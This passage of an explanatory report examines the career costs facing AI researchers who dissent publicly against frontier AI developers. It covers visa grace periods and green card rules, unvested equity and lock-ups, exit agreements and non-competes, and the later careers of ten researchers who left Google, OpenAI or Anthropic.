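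Courts can infer an employer's motive without an admission. Hinshaw's *Employers may Violate Federal Law by Refusing to hire Union Organizers* describes a case in which the court compared the staffing company Aerotek's treatment of four electricians who were union organizers with its treatment of other applicants. The court rejected as a pretext Aerotek's argument that the four used to earn too much for the available jobs. A researcher applying for a senior post may be the only person with her specialty, which leaves nobody to compare her with, and the developer may reject her without giving a reason that she could try to disprove.

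A run of refusals is weak evidence too. If someone with her record normally gets an offer from one in three applications, four independent refusals in a row would happen by chance about 20 percent of the time. She might also have interviewed badly because the dismissal had shaken her.

There seems to be no well-documented case of a frontier developer refusing to hire someone because of past dissent. The closest accounts are anonymous or about other kinds of work. *How to Stay Healthy and Well When an AI Frontier Lab Doesn't Like You*, an anonymous guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns of coordinated "professional blacklisting". It reports a threat from the leader of a frontier lab but does not name the lab or any job that someone was refused. In LeadDev's *AI skepticism is a quiet career killer* (2026), the engineer Sonu Kapoor, speaking about software jobs in general, recalls colleagues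 whose managers sidelined them for questioning the value of AI products, but he knew of nobody whose career had ended over it. Frontier developers may rarely refuse to hire dissenters, or they may do so without leaving any evidence.

Employers in Britain's construction industry kept a blacklist hidden for years. In 2009, the country's data protection regulator found that The Consulting Association had listed more than 3,200 workers who had taken part in union activities or blown the whistle. Alan Wainwright, a manager who had objected to firms logging their workers' union involvement, said he applied unsuccessfully for more than 150 jobs in 18 months. He and other workers sued 30 employers. Most of the claims settled, and Protect puts the total compensation at over £5.6 million.

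## What does dismissal mean for a researcher whose visa depends on the job?

A dismissed researcher on a work visa has limited time to find another job and may have to leave the country before her savings run out. This is because of visa dependence, meaning that a worker's right to stay in a country rests on one employer's sponsorship. An American citizen turned down by four frontier developers can keep applying for as long as her savings last. Wealth protects the visa holder less, because vested shares can pay her rent for years but don't extend her visa.

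It is hard to say how many frontier researchers are in this position. No frontier developer appears to publish the share of its researchers who come from abroad or hold visas. US Citizenship and Immigration Services publishes its decisions on petitions for H-1B work visas, broken down by employer. But these petitions aren't only for researchers, one person may need several over the years, and the counts leave out researchers with other visas or permanent residence.

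### What ends with the job

The H-1B is the usual US work visa for jobs that require a specialized degree. An employer petitions USCIS for a particular person in a particular job, and she loses the basis for her stay when that job ends. Since 2017, the regulation reproduced in NAFSA's *8 CFR 214.1* has let her stay for up to 60 consecutive days, or until her authorized stay runs out if that comes sooner. Her family can stay with her, but she can't work during this period. According to the law firm Fragomen's alert *United States* (2026), the grace period applies whether the worker quits or the employer ends the job, so a researcher who resigns in protest can use it too.

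Researchers use several other routes, and these differ in how easily a rival company can take over:

| Route | After the job ends | How a rival can hire her |
|---|---|---|
| H-1B | Up to 60 days | She can start once the rival files a petition |
| O-1, for extraordinary ability | Up to 60 days | USCIS must approve the rival's petition first |
| L-1, for transfers within a company | Up to 60 days | The rival must sponsor a different visa |
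| Practical training after a US degree | A limited total of days without work | She can usually start at once, but may need a new training plan |
| UK Skilled Worker | Usually 60 days from the Home Office's notice | The Home Office must approve a new application first |
| UK Global Talent | Her permission continues | She can start at once |

An H-1B worker can take a new job once the new employer files its petition, without waiting for a decision, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #62W*. The worker normally doesn't need a new place under the annual limit, which ETV Bharat's *US Proposes New Rule To Scrap 60-Day Grace Period For H-1B Workers* (2026) gives as 65,000 visas plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from American institutions.

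A researcher Google moved from London to California on an L-1 visa is in a much weaker position, because the visa only lets her work for companies in the same group. If she has never held an H-1B, a rival generally has to enter her in the annual H-1B lottery or show that she qualifies for an O-1. The lottery is held in the spring for jobs that start in October, so it doesn't help someone who loses her job in the autumn.

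Many researchers begin their careers on a student visa. According to NAFSA's *8 CFR 214.2(f)*, student status continues during authorized practical training after a degree. This training lasts up to a year, and science and engineering graduates can usually add two more. Graduates can be unemployed for a total of 90 days in the first year and 150 over all three. A graduate who took 50 days to find her first job therefore has only 40 left if the company dismisses her that year. The Department of Homeland Security has also proposed fees of up to $100,000 for this training, according to Fragomen. If employers had to pay them, recent graduates would have fewer potential employers.

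For a researcher at Google DeepMind in London, the effect of dismissal on her right to stay in the UK depends on her visa. A Skilled Worker visa requires a licensed sponsor, so if she loses her job, her employer reports it and the Home Office normally cuts her remaining permission to 60 days. With a Global Talent visa, which is for leading or promising researchers and requires no sponsor, she would lose her salary but could stay and work for anyone. A researcher who qualifies for Global Talent can therefore switch to it before she objects to anything, so that her right to stay no longer depends on her job.

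### From 1 October to 30 November

Suppose a frontier developer dismisses an H-1B researcher on Thursday 1 October 2026, the day OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni. She has two years left on her visa petition. The grace period begins on 2 October, and its 60th day is Monday 30 November. By then, a new employer must have filed a petition for her, or she must have applied for another status or left the country.

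She needs an offer well before that, which leaves her about six weeks to find a job. A new employer can't file a petition until the Labor Department has certified a form about the job's pay and conditions, which takes up to seven working days. If she accepts an offer on Friday 13 November and the company submits the form the following Monday, the certificate should arrive by 25 November, the day before Thanksgiving. The company then has two working days to file the petition.

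The employer has some control over this deadline because USCIS usually treats the last day for which a worker receives wages as the end of the job. If the company kept her on the payroll until 31 October, the 60th day would be 30 December. That extra month may matter more to a visa holder than the salary, but the company can refuse to give it.

If she has no sponsor by the end of November, she can apply to become a visitor. She can usually stay while USCIS considers the application, but she can't work. Shen (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, explains what happens if a worker then finds a job. The new employer has to file its own petition, and USCIS won't decide it until it has approved the change to visitor status. She would therefore lose the main advantage of the H-1B, the ability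 to start a new job on the day the employer files.

DHS can shorten or refuse the 60-day grace period. Fragomen reports that it rarely did so until recent months, but that refusals have become more common. Officials decide whether to allow the period when they review a later petition or application, so a researcher could find a job within six weeks, start work and only then learn that USCIS thinks she had no right to stay. She can't appeal a refusal to extend her stay.

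USCIS can excuse a researcher's late filing if extraordinary circumstances beyond her control caused the delay, she has not otherwise violated her status, and she isn't in deportation proceedings. A dismissal by itself probably would not count as extraordinary, since the rule is about people who have lost their jobs.

### Can a sought-after researcher find a sponsor in days?

Companies that pay millions of dollars for AI researchers can afford immigration lawyers. If a rival makes a dismissed H-1B researcher an offer within a week, she could start the new job within a few weeks, and her visa would have caused her little more than anxiety in the meantime. This is the best argument against treating visas as a major deterrent to dissent, and it is surely correct for some researchers.

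How far it extends depends on the length of the search. Suppose a researcher has the same chance of getting a suitable offer on any given day. Suppose also that a public statement carries a one-in-ten chance of dismissal, as in the earlier example, and that having to leave the country would cost her the equivalent of $1.5 million. That invented sum includes her partner's career, the children's schooling and a hurried house sale. The visa then adds this much to the expected cost of her statement:

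| Average time to an offer | Chance of no offer by 13 November | Added expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 5% | $7,000 |
| One month | 24% | $36,000 |
| Four months | 70% | $105,000 |

For the researcher in the earlier example, who needed four months to find work, an H-1B would raise the expected cost from $324,000 to $429,000. If the search took only two weeks, the visa would add little to the expected cost.

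A dissenter is likely to search longer than a colleague with the same skills, because hiring managers will want to ask around about her. Three weeks of informal inquiries would only irritate a citizen, but they would use up half of the visa holder's six weeks. A slow decision can therefore harm her as much as a refusal. She may also have to take the first offer she gets, even if it pays worse or involves work she had hoped to avoid.

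Some alternatives to working for a frontier developer are also harder for a visa holder. A dismissed citizen can start a company, consult freelance or spend six months writing about what she saw. An H-1B holder can't work for herself during the grace period, and it would be difficult to set up a company within six weeks that could credibly sponsor her. She can still move to an evaluator or an ordinary technology company, since those can sponsor visas too.

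Korbak, Wang and Balesni had apparently announced no new jobs by the end of November. They may have had offers they didn't mention, or wanted time to campaign. We can't infer their immigration status from the lack of announcements. But a researcher on an H-1B who went through October and November without taking a new job, as they seem to have done, would have reached the deadline without a sponsor.

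Official statistics don't establish how often people find a sponsor in time. Zee News' *H-1B workers could lose 60-day job search window under new US pan* cites DHS figures showing that an average of 65,752 workers a year on the affected visas lost or changed jobs between fiscal years 2021 and 2025. DHS estimates that a new employer filed a petition during the grace period for 3,795 of them, or 5.77 percent according to ETV Bharat.

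The 65,752 include people who changed employers by choice, most of whom would have gone straight from one job to the next without using the grace period, so the petitions' 6 percent share of that total is not the success rate for people who lost their jobs. If a tenth of the group had lost their jobs, the same number of petitions would mean that 58 percent of them found a sponsor in time. If half had, it would be about 12 percent. The published totals don't show which is closer.

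The H-1B workers who found a new sponsor during the grace period had a median wage of $131,000 in fiscal 2025, a fraction of what a frontier researcher earns. The top H-1B sponsors include consultancies such as Deloitte and outsourcing firms such as Infosys, according to Prothom Alo's *Trump administration proposes ending 60-day H-1B visa grace period after job loss*. Frontier researchers are probably better at finding a new sponsor than the average visa holder, but we can't infer from the average how a researcher with a public quarrel would do.

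### If the 60 days disappear

On 11 September 2026, DHS proposed abolishing the 60-day grace period. A worker would be out of status the day after her job ended, so the researcher dismissed on 1 October would have to leave at once unless she had another right to stay. The public could comment until 10 November, and Prokerala's *H-1B grace period plan draws 31,000 comments* (2026) counted 31,383 comments by that evening. DHS had not published a final rule when El Cronista's *Foreign workers who lose their jobs in the U.S* reviewed the proposal after the deadline, so the grace period still applied.

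DHS argues that a worker's status should depend directly on the job she was admitted to do, and that dropping the grace period would reduce USCIS's workload. Officials had to consider whether the grace period applied in more than 1.9 million filings between October 2017 and May 2026. Shen replies that DHS hasn't shown how many of these needed more than a quick check, and that the change would create extra work as dismissed employees rushed to apply for visitor status. The Chamber has an interest in the outcome because it represents employers who want to hire these workers, but its point about the missing estimate is fair.

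A dismissed researcher risks ending up in immigration court. Employers of H-1B and O-1 workers must tell the government immediately when a job ends, and Fragomen thinks this could make those workers more likely to face the first step toward deportation. DHS puts the cost of attending a hearing at $204 to $300 per person in time and travel, according to El Cronista. The department accepts that workers could also lose income while they look for a job from abroad. At the $60,000 monthly pay in the earlier example, a researcher would lose $240,000 over a four-month absence.

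The proposal would have much less effect on someone who changes jobs quietly, because she can wait to resign until her new employer has filed its petition. The full effect would fall on people whose jobs end before they have another, including anyone fired without warning. A visa holder who disagreed with her company would therefore have a strong reason to secure a new job before criticizing it, or not to criticize it at all. In Hirschman's terms, the rule would make voice more dangerous while leaving exit mostly unaffected.

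She would also find it harder to come back. A company can now hire someone during the grace period and put her to work as soon as it files a petition. Without the grace period, Shen writes, the company would have to wait for USCIS to decide the petition, and then for a visa, travel and readmission. DHS presumes that employers will either go through that process or offer the job to an equally qualified American. A frontier developer that might wait several months for a researcher it badly wanted would be less likely to wait for one it already had doubts about.

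### The $100,000 fee

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on certain new H-1B petitions. It applied to petitions for workers outside the United States, as Clark Hill's *First Circuit Reinstates District Court’s Order Vacating $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026) explains, though many visa holders had feared it would apply whenever they changed employers. A rival that hired a researcher in San Francisco during her grace period and asked USCIS to extend her stay would not have owed the fee.

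The courts then stopped the government from collecting the fee. Judge Leo Sorokin struck it down on 8 June 2026, in a suit brought by 20 states, as a tax that Congress had never approved. Four days later he put his decision on hold while the government sought relief from the appeals court. That court refused on 24 July, while the government's appeal was still pending. Klasko Immigration Law Partners (2026) noted that the proclamation behind the fee would in any case expire on 20 September unless the administration extended it.

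The fee still matters as a precedent because it shows what could happen to a researcher who misses the deadline. National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds* (2026) describes the fee as covering people whom a consulate abroad would process, which would often include a dismissed researcher who had left the country. If the government abolished the grace period and a similar fee returned, a researcher's surprise dismissal could mean that the next employer had to pay $100,000 for a job change that would otherwise have been free.

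For a frontier developer, the fee would be a small addition to a pay package worth millions, but a nonprofit evaluator might not be able to afford it. Few employers of any kind were willing to pay the original fee. Financial Express' *Can Trump reinstate the $100,000 H-1B fee?* cites a Center for Immigration Studies estimate that only about 85 had done so by February 2026. The fee would therefore do the most harm at nonprofits, where a safety researcher who can't get another frontier job would otherwise look for work.

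### When a green card application survives

A green card (permanent residence) ends visa dependence, but workers usually get one through their employer. The company normally has to show the Labor Department that it couldn't find a qualified American for the job. It then petitions USCIS on the worker's behalf. Once a visa is available, which can take many years for someone born in India or China, the worker applies for the green card.

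A worker who loses her job partway through may keep a great deal or almost nothing. DHS proposed rules on this in its *Retention of EB-1, EB-2, and EB-3 Immigrant Workers* (2015), and the final version, from 2016, also created the 60-day grace period. Fredrikson, a law firm, summarizes USCIS's answers on the subject, including that an employer's withdrawal doesn't always cancel an approved petition. The outcome depends mainly on how much time has passed:

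| Stage when the job ends | What she keeps |
|---|---|
| USCIS hasn't approved the employer's petition | Usually nothing, so a new employer starts again |
| USCIS approved the petition less than 180 days ago, and the employer withdraws it | Her place in the queue |
| USCIS approved the petition at least 180 days ago | Her place in the queue and the approval, but a new employer must usually file its own petition |
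| Her own green card application has been pending for at least 180 days, with a valid petition behind it | The application, if her new job is in the same or a similar occupation |

Suppose USCIS approved a researcher's petition on 1 May 2026, which makes 28 October the 180th day. If her employer dismisses her on 1 October and withdraws the petition that week, she loses the approval. If the employer waits until November to withdraw it, the approval survives. This is true even if the company withdraws petitions routinely and has no wish to punish her. A cautious researcher therefore has a reason to put off a dispute until the date has passed.

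A researcher with a strong enough record can avoid some of this by filing her own petition, based on extraordinary ability or on the national interest of her work. No employer can withdraw it. She still needs a lawful way to stay until a green card is available, but if she has already applied for the green card itself, she can usually stay and get a work permit while she waits. Someone two years out of graduate school will find it harder to qualify, so the best-known researchers are the least exposed.

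A job at a frontier developer doesn't guarantee a green card. Kai Chen, a Canadian who had worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 model, had lived in the United States for 12 years when the government refused Chen a green card in April 2025. Noam Brown, a colleague, announced the refusal and called it deeply concerning. There is no sign that Chen had criticized OpenAI or that the company had anything to gain from the refusal, so this isn't a case of retaliation. But OpenAI wanted to help, and Chen planned to keep working for the company from Vancouver. A researcher who got the same news a week after her dismissal would not have that option.

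### How much do visas tie workers to their employers?

H-1B workers change jobs fairly often. In a 2019 study, the economists Jennifer Hunt and Bin Xie used the National Survey of College Graduates, a large US government survey, to compare people on temporary work visas with similar Americans. The two groups left jobs voluntarily at about the same rate. However, the rate at which visa holders changed jobs jumped when they received permanent residence. From this, Hunt and Xie estimated that applying for a green card had reduced their mobility by about 20 percent.

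This finding fits the visa rules well. An H-1B alone is fairly easy to take to a new employer, while a half-finished green card application is a strong reason to stay. But workers who move voluntarily usually already have an offer, so the finding is evidence that visa holders can leave at a time they choose. It doesn't show how they fare when they are dismissed.

Pay also seems to depend on immigration status. Sankar Mukhopadhyay and David Oxborrow estimated in 2012 that a green card raised the pay of employer-sponsored immigrants by about $11,860 a year. They used a 2003 survey of new permanent residents and compared changes in pay among people with similar characteristics. This method can miss differences that the survey didn't record, such as ambition. Still, the result is what one would expect if employers have more power to hold down the pay of workers who can't easily leave.

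Neither study was about AI researchers, and $11,860 is small compared with pay at a frontier lab. Competition may well have removed most of the pay gap at the top of the market. But visa holders might still feel less able to speak up than their colleagues, because a rival's offer protects them after a dismissal only if it arrives in time.

### Protection for reports about visa rules

Immigration law protects some H-1B workers who report their employer. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #62R* (2016), a company may not retaliate against someone for disclosing an alleged breach of the H-1B rules to the employer or anyone else. The ban covers current and former employees and job applicants, both American and foreign, and a company that violates it faces penalties.

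If a worker can document this kind of retaliation, USCIS may also treat it as an extraordinary circumstance and excuse a gap in status that would normally prevent an extension. That would greatly help a researcher who had spent more than 60 days looking for a job.

But the protection covers only reports about violations of the visa rules. A researcher is covered if she reports that her company pays H-1B engineers less than it promised the government, but has to rely on general whistleblower law if she reports that it hid a dangerous test result. A court might eventually decide that her dismissal was illegal, but it is very unlikely to do so within 60 days, so she could already have left the country by the time she won.

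### Has a visa kept anyone silent?

No researcher at a frontier developer appears to have said publicly that a visa kept them from speaking, and nobody has documented the effect at these companies. The idea that AI researchers stay silent because of their visas is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, from visa rules and from what other visa holders do.

As with other fears of retaliation, the researchers most afraid of losing their visas over dissent have the most reason to hide it. Anonymity helps less on a small team, where colleagues may know who is waiting for a green card. The fear may also be rare, perhaps because the most sought-after researchers trust that they could find another sponsor and others already have permanent residence.

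If visas keep researchers quiet, some should begin to sign letters and criticize their employers soon after they get a green card, which is when Hunt and Xie saw job changes rise sharply. An anonymous survey of staff at frontier AI companies could test this by asking when each respondent became a permanent resident and when they first raised a concern, so nobody would have to admit to being afraid. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

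## What do unvested equity and employment contracts add to the cost?

A green card ends a researcher's dependence on her employer's sponsorship, but much of her pay may still depend on keeping the job. Frontier developers pay partly in shares that staff earn over several years. Employment contracts can restrict what she says about the company after she leaves and how soon she can work for a rival.

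### What she forfeits by leaving

Vesting is how an employee earns shares that the company has promised her. The company may promise options, which let her buy shares at a fixed price, or restricted stock units, which turn into shares without her paying for them.

A common schedule in the technology industry lasts four years. Nothing vests during the first year, a quarter of the grant vests on the first anniversary, and the rest follows in small installments. Suppose a researcher joins a frontier developer on these terms, with restricted stock units worth $4 million. If she leaves after exactly one year, she keeps $1 million and loses $3 million:

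| When she leaves | Share of the grant vested | Loss at the original share price | Loss if the price has tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day before her first anniversary | 0% | $4 million | $12 million |
| After one year | 25% | $3 million | $9 million |
| After two years | 50% | $2 million | $6 million |
| After three years | 75% | $1 million | $3 million |

The researcher in the earlier example, with $2 million in unvested equity, could be halfway through such a grant. A new hire has more unvested equity to lose. After eleven months at the company, she also has a strong reason to keep an objection to herself for a few more weeks.

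The $3 million overstates her loss if she can find a similar job, because she would have had to work three more years to earn it, and a rival would pay her for those years too. A new four-year grant of $4 million would give her $1 million a year, the same as she gave up. But if her old employer's share price has tripled since the grant, her old shares were paying her $3 million a year, and the same offer leaves her $6 million worse off over the three years. A rival would have to match what those shares are worth now, which is much more than they were worth when her employer promised them.

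Anthropic's share price did triple in 2026. The company arranged a share sale in April at $25.91, according to IBTimes UK, and listed on the stock market in November at $83. On 30 June its outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion after subtracting the cost of exercising them, and roughly $48 billion of that had not yet vested. The unvested part averages about $9 million for each of the 5,300 people Anthropic employed in September. A typical researcher's holding could be very different, because early employees probably have far more options than recent hires. Still, the average suggests that the $2 million in the earlier example is low for Anthropic.

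### Sales that the company controls

Vested shares in a private company can be hard to sell. There is no public market, and the company usually restricts transfers, so staff have to wait for a company-organized sale and meet its conditions. In May 2025, Anthropic offered to buy shares from current and former employees who had worked there for at least two years. Each could sell up to 20 percent of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Someone who had left after 18 months could keep her vested shares but not sell them in this buyback. The April 2026 sale was open to "selected shareholders", again including some former employees.

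A company that chooses who may sell shares can punish a critic by leaving her out of a sale, even if she keeps all her shares. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this. Being left out doesn't necessarily make someone poorer in the long run, since shares held from the April sale until November more than tripled in value. But a researcher who has just lost her salary may need the money in April, and she can't know that the price will rise.

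### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. A lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period after a listing, limited employees to selling 10 percent of their covered shares on the first day. They can sell another 35 percent after the company publishes its 2026 results early next year. After that, most will need a preset trading plan, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. They must set the number of shares, the price and the date during a five-day window around quarterly results, and many must then wait 60 days before the first sale.

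A researcher with 100,000 vested shares could have sold 10,000 of them on the first day, for $830,000 before tax at the offer price. That would replace the $60,000 monthly pay in the earlier example for almost 14 months. The next 35,000 would bring in $2.9 million if the price held, but it may not. The shares closed 17.1 percent above the offer price on the first day, then fell by as much as 10 percent in premarket trading on the second, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

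The early sales make the risk easier to bear because they give her cash to fall back on, but she would still lose just as much equity if Anthropic dismissed her. Former employees could also sell in the first release, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, although the terms vary between holders. Once the lock-up ends, the company will have much less control over whether a former employee can sell.

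The listing therefore helped long-serving staff most. A researcher who joined in the summer of 2026 may have no vested shares to sell. She can now see every day how much her unvested shares are worth, and if the price rises, she would lose more by being dismissed.

Trading plans could also affect when someone speaks up. A researcher who learns of a dangerous test result, sells her shares and then makes the result public might be accused of insider trading. A trading plan she set up before she knew about the result would help her answer that accusation. Without one, she might have to wait months to sell, and would still own the shares when her disclosure affected their price.

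Some employees intend to give away much of their equity. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic issues special voting shares to staff almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged to charity, and he noted in the week of the listing that Jacob Coxon has pledged to donate his equity. These employees may care less about becoming rich, but forfeiting equity would still reduce what they can give. If a researcher planned to donate $3 million in unvested equity to prevent disease and lost her job for objecting, the charity would lose that money, so she might think it more generous to stay silent.

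### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI could threaten to take away equity that its staff had already earned. The journalist Kelsey Piper saw the company's exit agreement and described it in a passage that Simon Willison reprinted on his blog. The agreement banned departing employees from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the ban existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

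Former employees are normally the safest critics, because a company can't dismiss them. Under these terms, criticism could still be very expensive. The added expected cost is

q × (V + D)

where q is the chance that the company enforces the agreement, V is the vested equity at stake and D is the cost of a legal fight. With an invented 5 percent chance of enforcement, $1.7 million in equity and $300,000 in legal costs, the agreement would add $100,000 to the expected cost of a critical interview. And because the money was already hers, OpenAI would be getting her silence without paying anything extra for it.

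The secrecy clause also makes it hard to judge how staff felt about the company in those years, because a former employee who said nothing may have been content or may have signed the agreement. Job applicants couldn't easily find out about the terms, so they had little chance to negotiate them before joining.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left OpenAI in April 2024, with about $1.7 million at stake. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he wrote that he had lost trust in OpenAI to behave responsibly around the time it builds artificial general intelligence, and said he gave up his equity to stay free to criticize the company.

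Kokotajlo had expected to lose his vested equity, but he kept it. In May 2024, after Piper's reporting, Sam Altman apologized and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the terms and released former employees from their promises not to criticize it, except where the promise was mutual. It also told them it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed.

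If Altman's statement is accurate, no one lost vested shares under the agreement, but the threat of losing them could still do harm by pressuring people to comply. When Kokotajlo refused, he couldn't have known the outcome and had to assume that OpenAI might take his vested shares, as its document allowed.

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements with staff. They alleged that the company had made staff give up their right to rewards for reporting violations and get its permission before giving information to the authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected such reports and that it had already changed its exit terms. The SEC does not appear to have announced any penalty or other outcome.

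The thirteen "Right to Warn" signers published their letter in June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI released its former staff from non-disparagement agreements. They may not yet have trusted a promise made under pressure from the press, which may help explain why they asked companies not to interfere with vested equity and why two former employees still withheld their names.

### Waiting a year to join a rival

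A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after her job ends. California courts won't enforce them against most workers, and since 2023 the state's ban has also covered agreements made elsewhere, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*. So a researcher who leaves OpenAI in San Francisco on Friday can start at Anthropic on Monday. In Britain, an employer can enforce a non-compete if it is reasonable and protects a legitimate business interest.

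Google DeepMind uses noncompete clauses in London. Former employees told Business Insider that the clauses last up to 12 months and that the company usually keeps paying the person's salary (HR Grapevine, 2025). The length depends on the person's seniority and how important their work is to Google's Gemini models. TechSpot reports that DeepMind also uses long notice periods, during which someone who has resigned is still employed by the company.

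Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director now at Microsoft, wrote to DeepMind's staff that "every week one of you reaches out to me in despair" to ask how to escape these terms. He advised them not to sign contracts that include them. Microsoft competes with DeepMind and would benefit if DeepMind's staff could leave faster. Tom's Hardware's *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing* suggests that experienced researchers have enough bargaining power to avoid such contracts. A new PhD graduate is less likely to have that power. Google answered that its contracts were "in line with market standards" and that it used non-competes selectively. It does not appear to have published how many employees the non-competes cover.

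A year's salary for not working reduces the loss of pay between jobs in the cost formula, perhaps to zero, but a researcher can still lose what she could have earned at the rival. Suppose Anthropic had offered a DeepMind researcher a $4 million grant in April 2026, priced at the $25.91 of that month's share sale. She would have received about 154,000 shares, worth $12.8 million at the listing price. If she had to wait until November, the same $4 million would have bought about 48,000 shares. The seven-month delay would have cost her $8.8 million before tax, though she could not have known this in advance. If the price had fallen, she would have received more shares by waiting.

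The rival may not wait, because a team that needs someone to fix a problem in its next model will probably hire another person before the year is over. By the time the researcher is free, she will also know less about current methods, which is partly why her old employer wanted the delay. A dissenter in London may therefore find that no frontier developer can hire her immediately, even if many would like to.

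Evaluators, universities and government institutes usually don't compete with Google, so she may still be free to join one. She might also use the time to write about what she saw. But if she is serving notice, she is still an employee, and criticizing Google publicly could give it grounds to dismiss her and stop her pay.

The difference between a notice period and a non-compete matters even more to someone on a Skilled Worker visa. During a notice period she still has a job, so her sponsorship can continue. If her job has ended and a 12-month non-compete begins, she has 60 days to find a new sponsor, and it can't be a competitor.

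A researcher whom Google dismissed might be free of her non-compete. Under English law, an employer that dismisses someone in breach of contract, for example by not giving the notice it owes, generally can't enforce the non-compete afterward. But she might have to prove the breach in court, and a cautious rival might wait for the ruling before hiring her.

### DeepMind staff and the lifetime ban on criticism

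Some British contracts at Google DeepMind also barred staff for life from criticizing Google. Andreas Kirsch signed an agreement with this clause in 2024. In September 2026, he wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. He says he raised the clause with the company in a formal disclosure that month and that nothing changed. In October he resigned over Google's military work and posted the clause on X, writing that it "forbids any criticism forever", according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

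Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, spoke out on the same day. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had stopped working in April, the day after Google announced a classified AI deal with the Pentagon, and used sick leave and vacation until she resigned. She told the BBC that colleagues were "scared of retaliation and putting their career at risk". She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but that "being sued by Google is different".

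That distinction is sensible, because being fired would have meant losing one job, but she could have spent years fighting a lawsuit from a company with almost unlimited money for lawyers. Google does not appear to have sued either of them.

After Liguori's interview, some current staff in Britain found the same clause in their own contracts. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984". They wanted Google to remove the clause so that they could warn the public about the risks of AI. One of them said that the public "deserves to know" about AI's harms and often found out only through employees, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. This employee and another spoke to The Washington Post anonymously because they feared action by the company.

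Google partly backed down. On 30 October an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility" and had recently removed the lifetime restriction from contracts for new hires. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* reports that Google had also told the BBC that it has channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation.

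Google made the concession nine days after Kirsch and Liguori went public, but Kirsch says his internal complaint achieved nothing. The concession has two large gaps. First, Google promised nothing to people who criticize it while they still work there, and new contracts can still restrict them until they leave. Second, existing contracts keep the old wording, so a researcher who signed in 2024 has to rely on an executive's word that the company won't use it. She might reasonably trust that promise today and still wonder whether a different executive would keep it in ten years.

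According to IBTimes UK, one employee doubted that Google could enforce the ban and thought its purpose was to scare staff into silence. British law voids such a clause where it would stop a legally protected disclosure. Google may have used standard wording without thinking about AI risk, in which case it would lose little by deleting the clause from existing contracts, as its staff asked. Google did not say in its 3 November statement whether it would do so.

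## What became of the careers of researchers who dissented?

Most researchers who publicly fell out with a frontier developer found other work, but few joined another frontier developer. The table lists ten people who left Google, OpenAI or Anthropic between 2020 and 2026, with each person's situation at the end of November 2026 or the last one publicly known.

| Researcher | Employer and year of leaving | Form of dissent | How they left | Next post | Later job at a frontier developer? |
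|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru | Google, 2020 | Paper on the risks of language models; internal criticism | Disputed: resignation or dismissal | Founded the DAIR institute | None known |
| Margaret Mitchell | Google, 2021 | Criticized Google's treatment of Gebru | Dismissal, with an allegation about confidential files | Hugging Face | None known |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI, 2024 | Security memo to the board | Dismissal, with an allegation of leaking | Founded an investment fund | None known |
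| Pavel Izmailov | OpenAI, 2024 | None publicly known | Dismissal, with an allegation of leaking | Anthropic, later New York University | Yes |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, 2024 | Public criticism on leaving | Resignation | Anthropic | Yes |
| William Saunders | OpenAI, 2024 | Open letter and Senate testimony after leaving | Resignation | Unclear | None known |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, 2024 | Refused a non-disparagement agreement; public criticism | Resignation | AI Futures Project, a nonprofit | None known |
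| Steven Adler | OpenAI, 2024 | Public criticism after leaving | Resignation | Independent writing and research (2025) | None known |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, 2026 | Magazine essay on leaving | Resignation | None announced | None known |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, 2026 | Public posts on leaving | Resignation | None yet; plans to join a nonprofit | None known |

Nobody knows how many of the ten applied to frontier developers, so the two hires can't be turned into a success rate. The rate would be 20 percent if all ten applied and 100 percent if only Leike and Izmailov did. Robinson and Coxon had also been out of their jobs for less than three months.

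*Whistleblowing as a Shield* (El Touny, 2026) says that people who spoke up about AI "became industry pariahs" and that some couldn't find work immediately, but it doesn't name those who had trouble. Its list of whistleblowers includes Leike, who had a new job within two weeks, and Neel Nanda, who was working at Google DeepMind when he signed the "Right to Warn" letter. The description may fit others on the list, but it doesn't fit the whole group.

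The table includes Izmailov because of OpenAI's accusation against him; he doesn't appear to have criticized the company in public. In April 2024 The Information reported, citing one unnamed person, that OpenAI had fired him and Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information. Izmailov had worked on safety before moving to research on reasoning.

### Gebru's disputed departure

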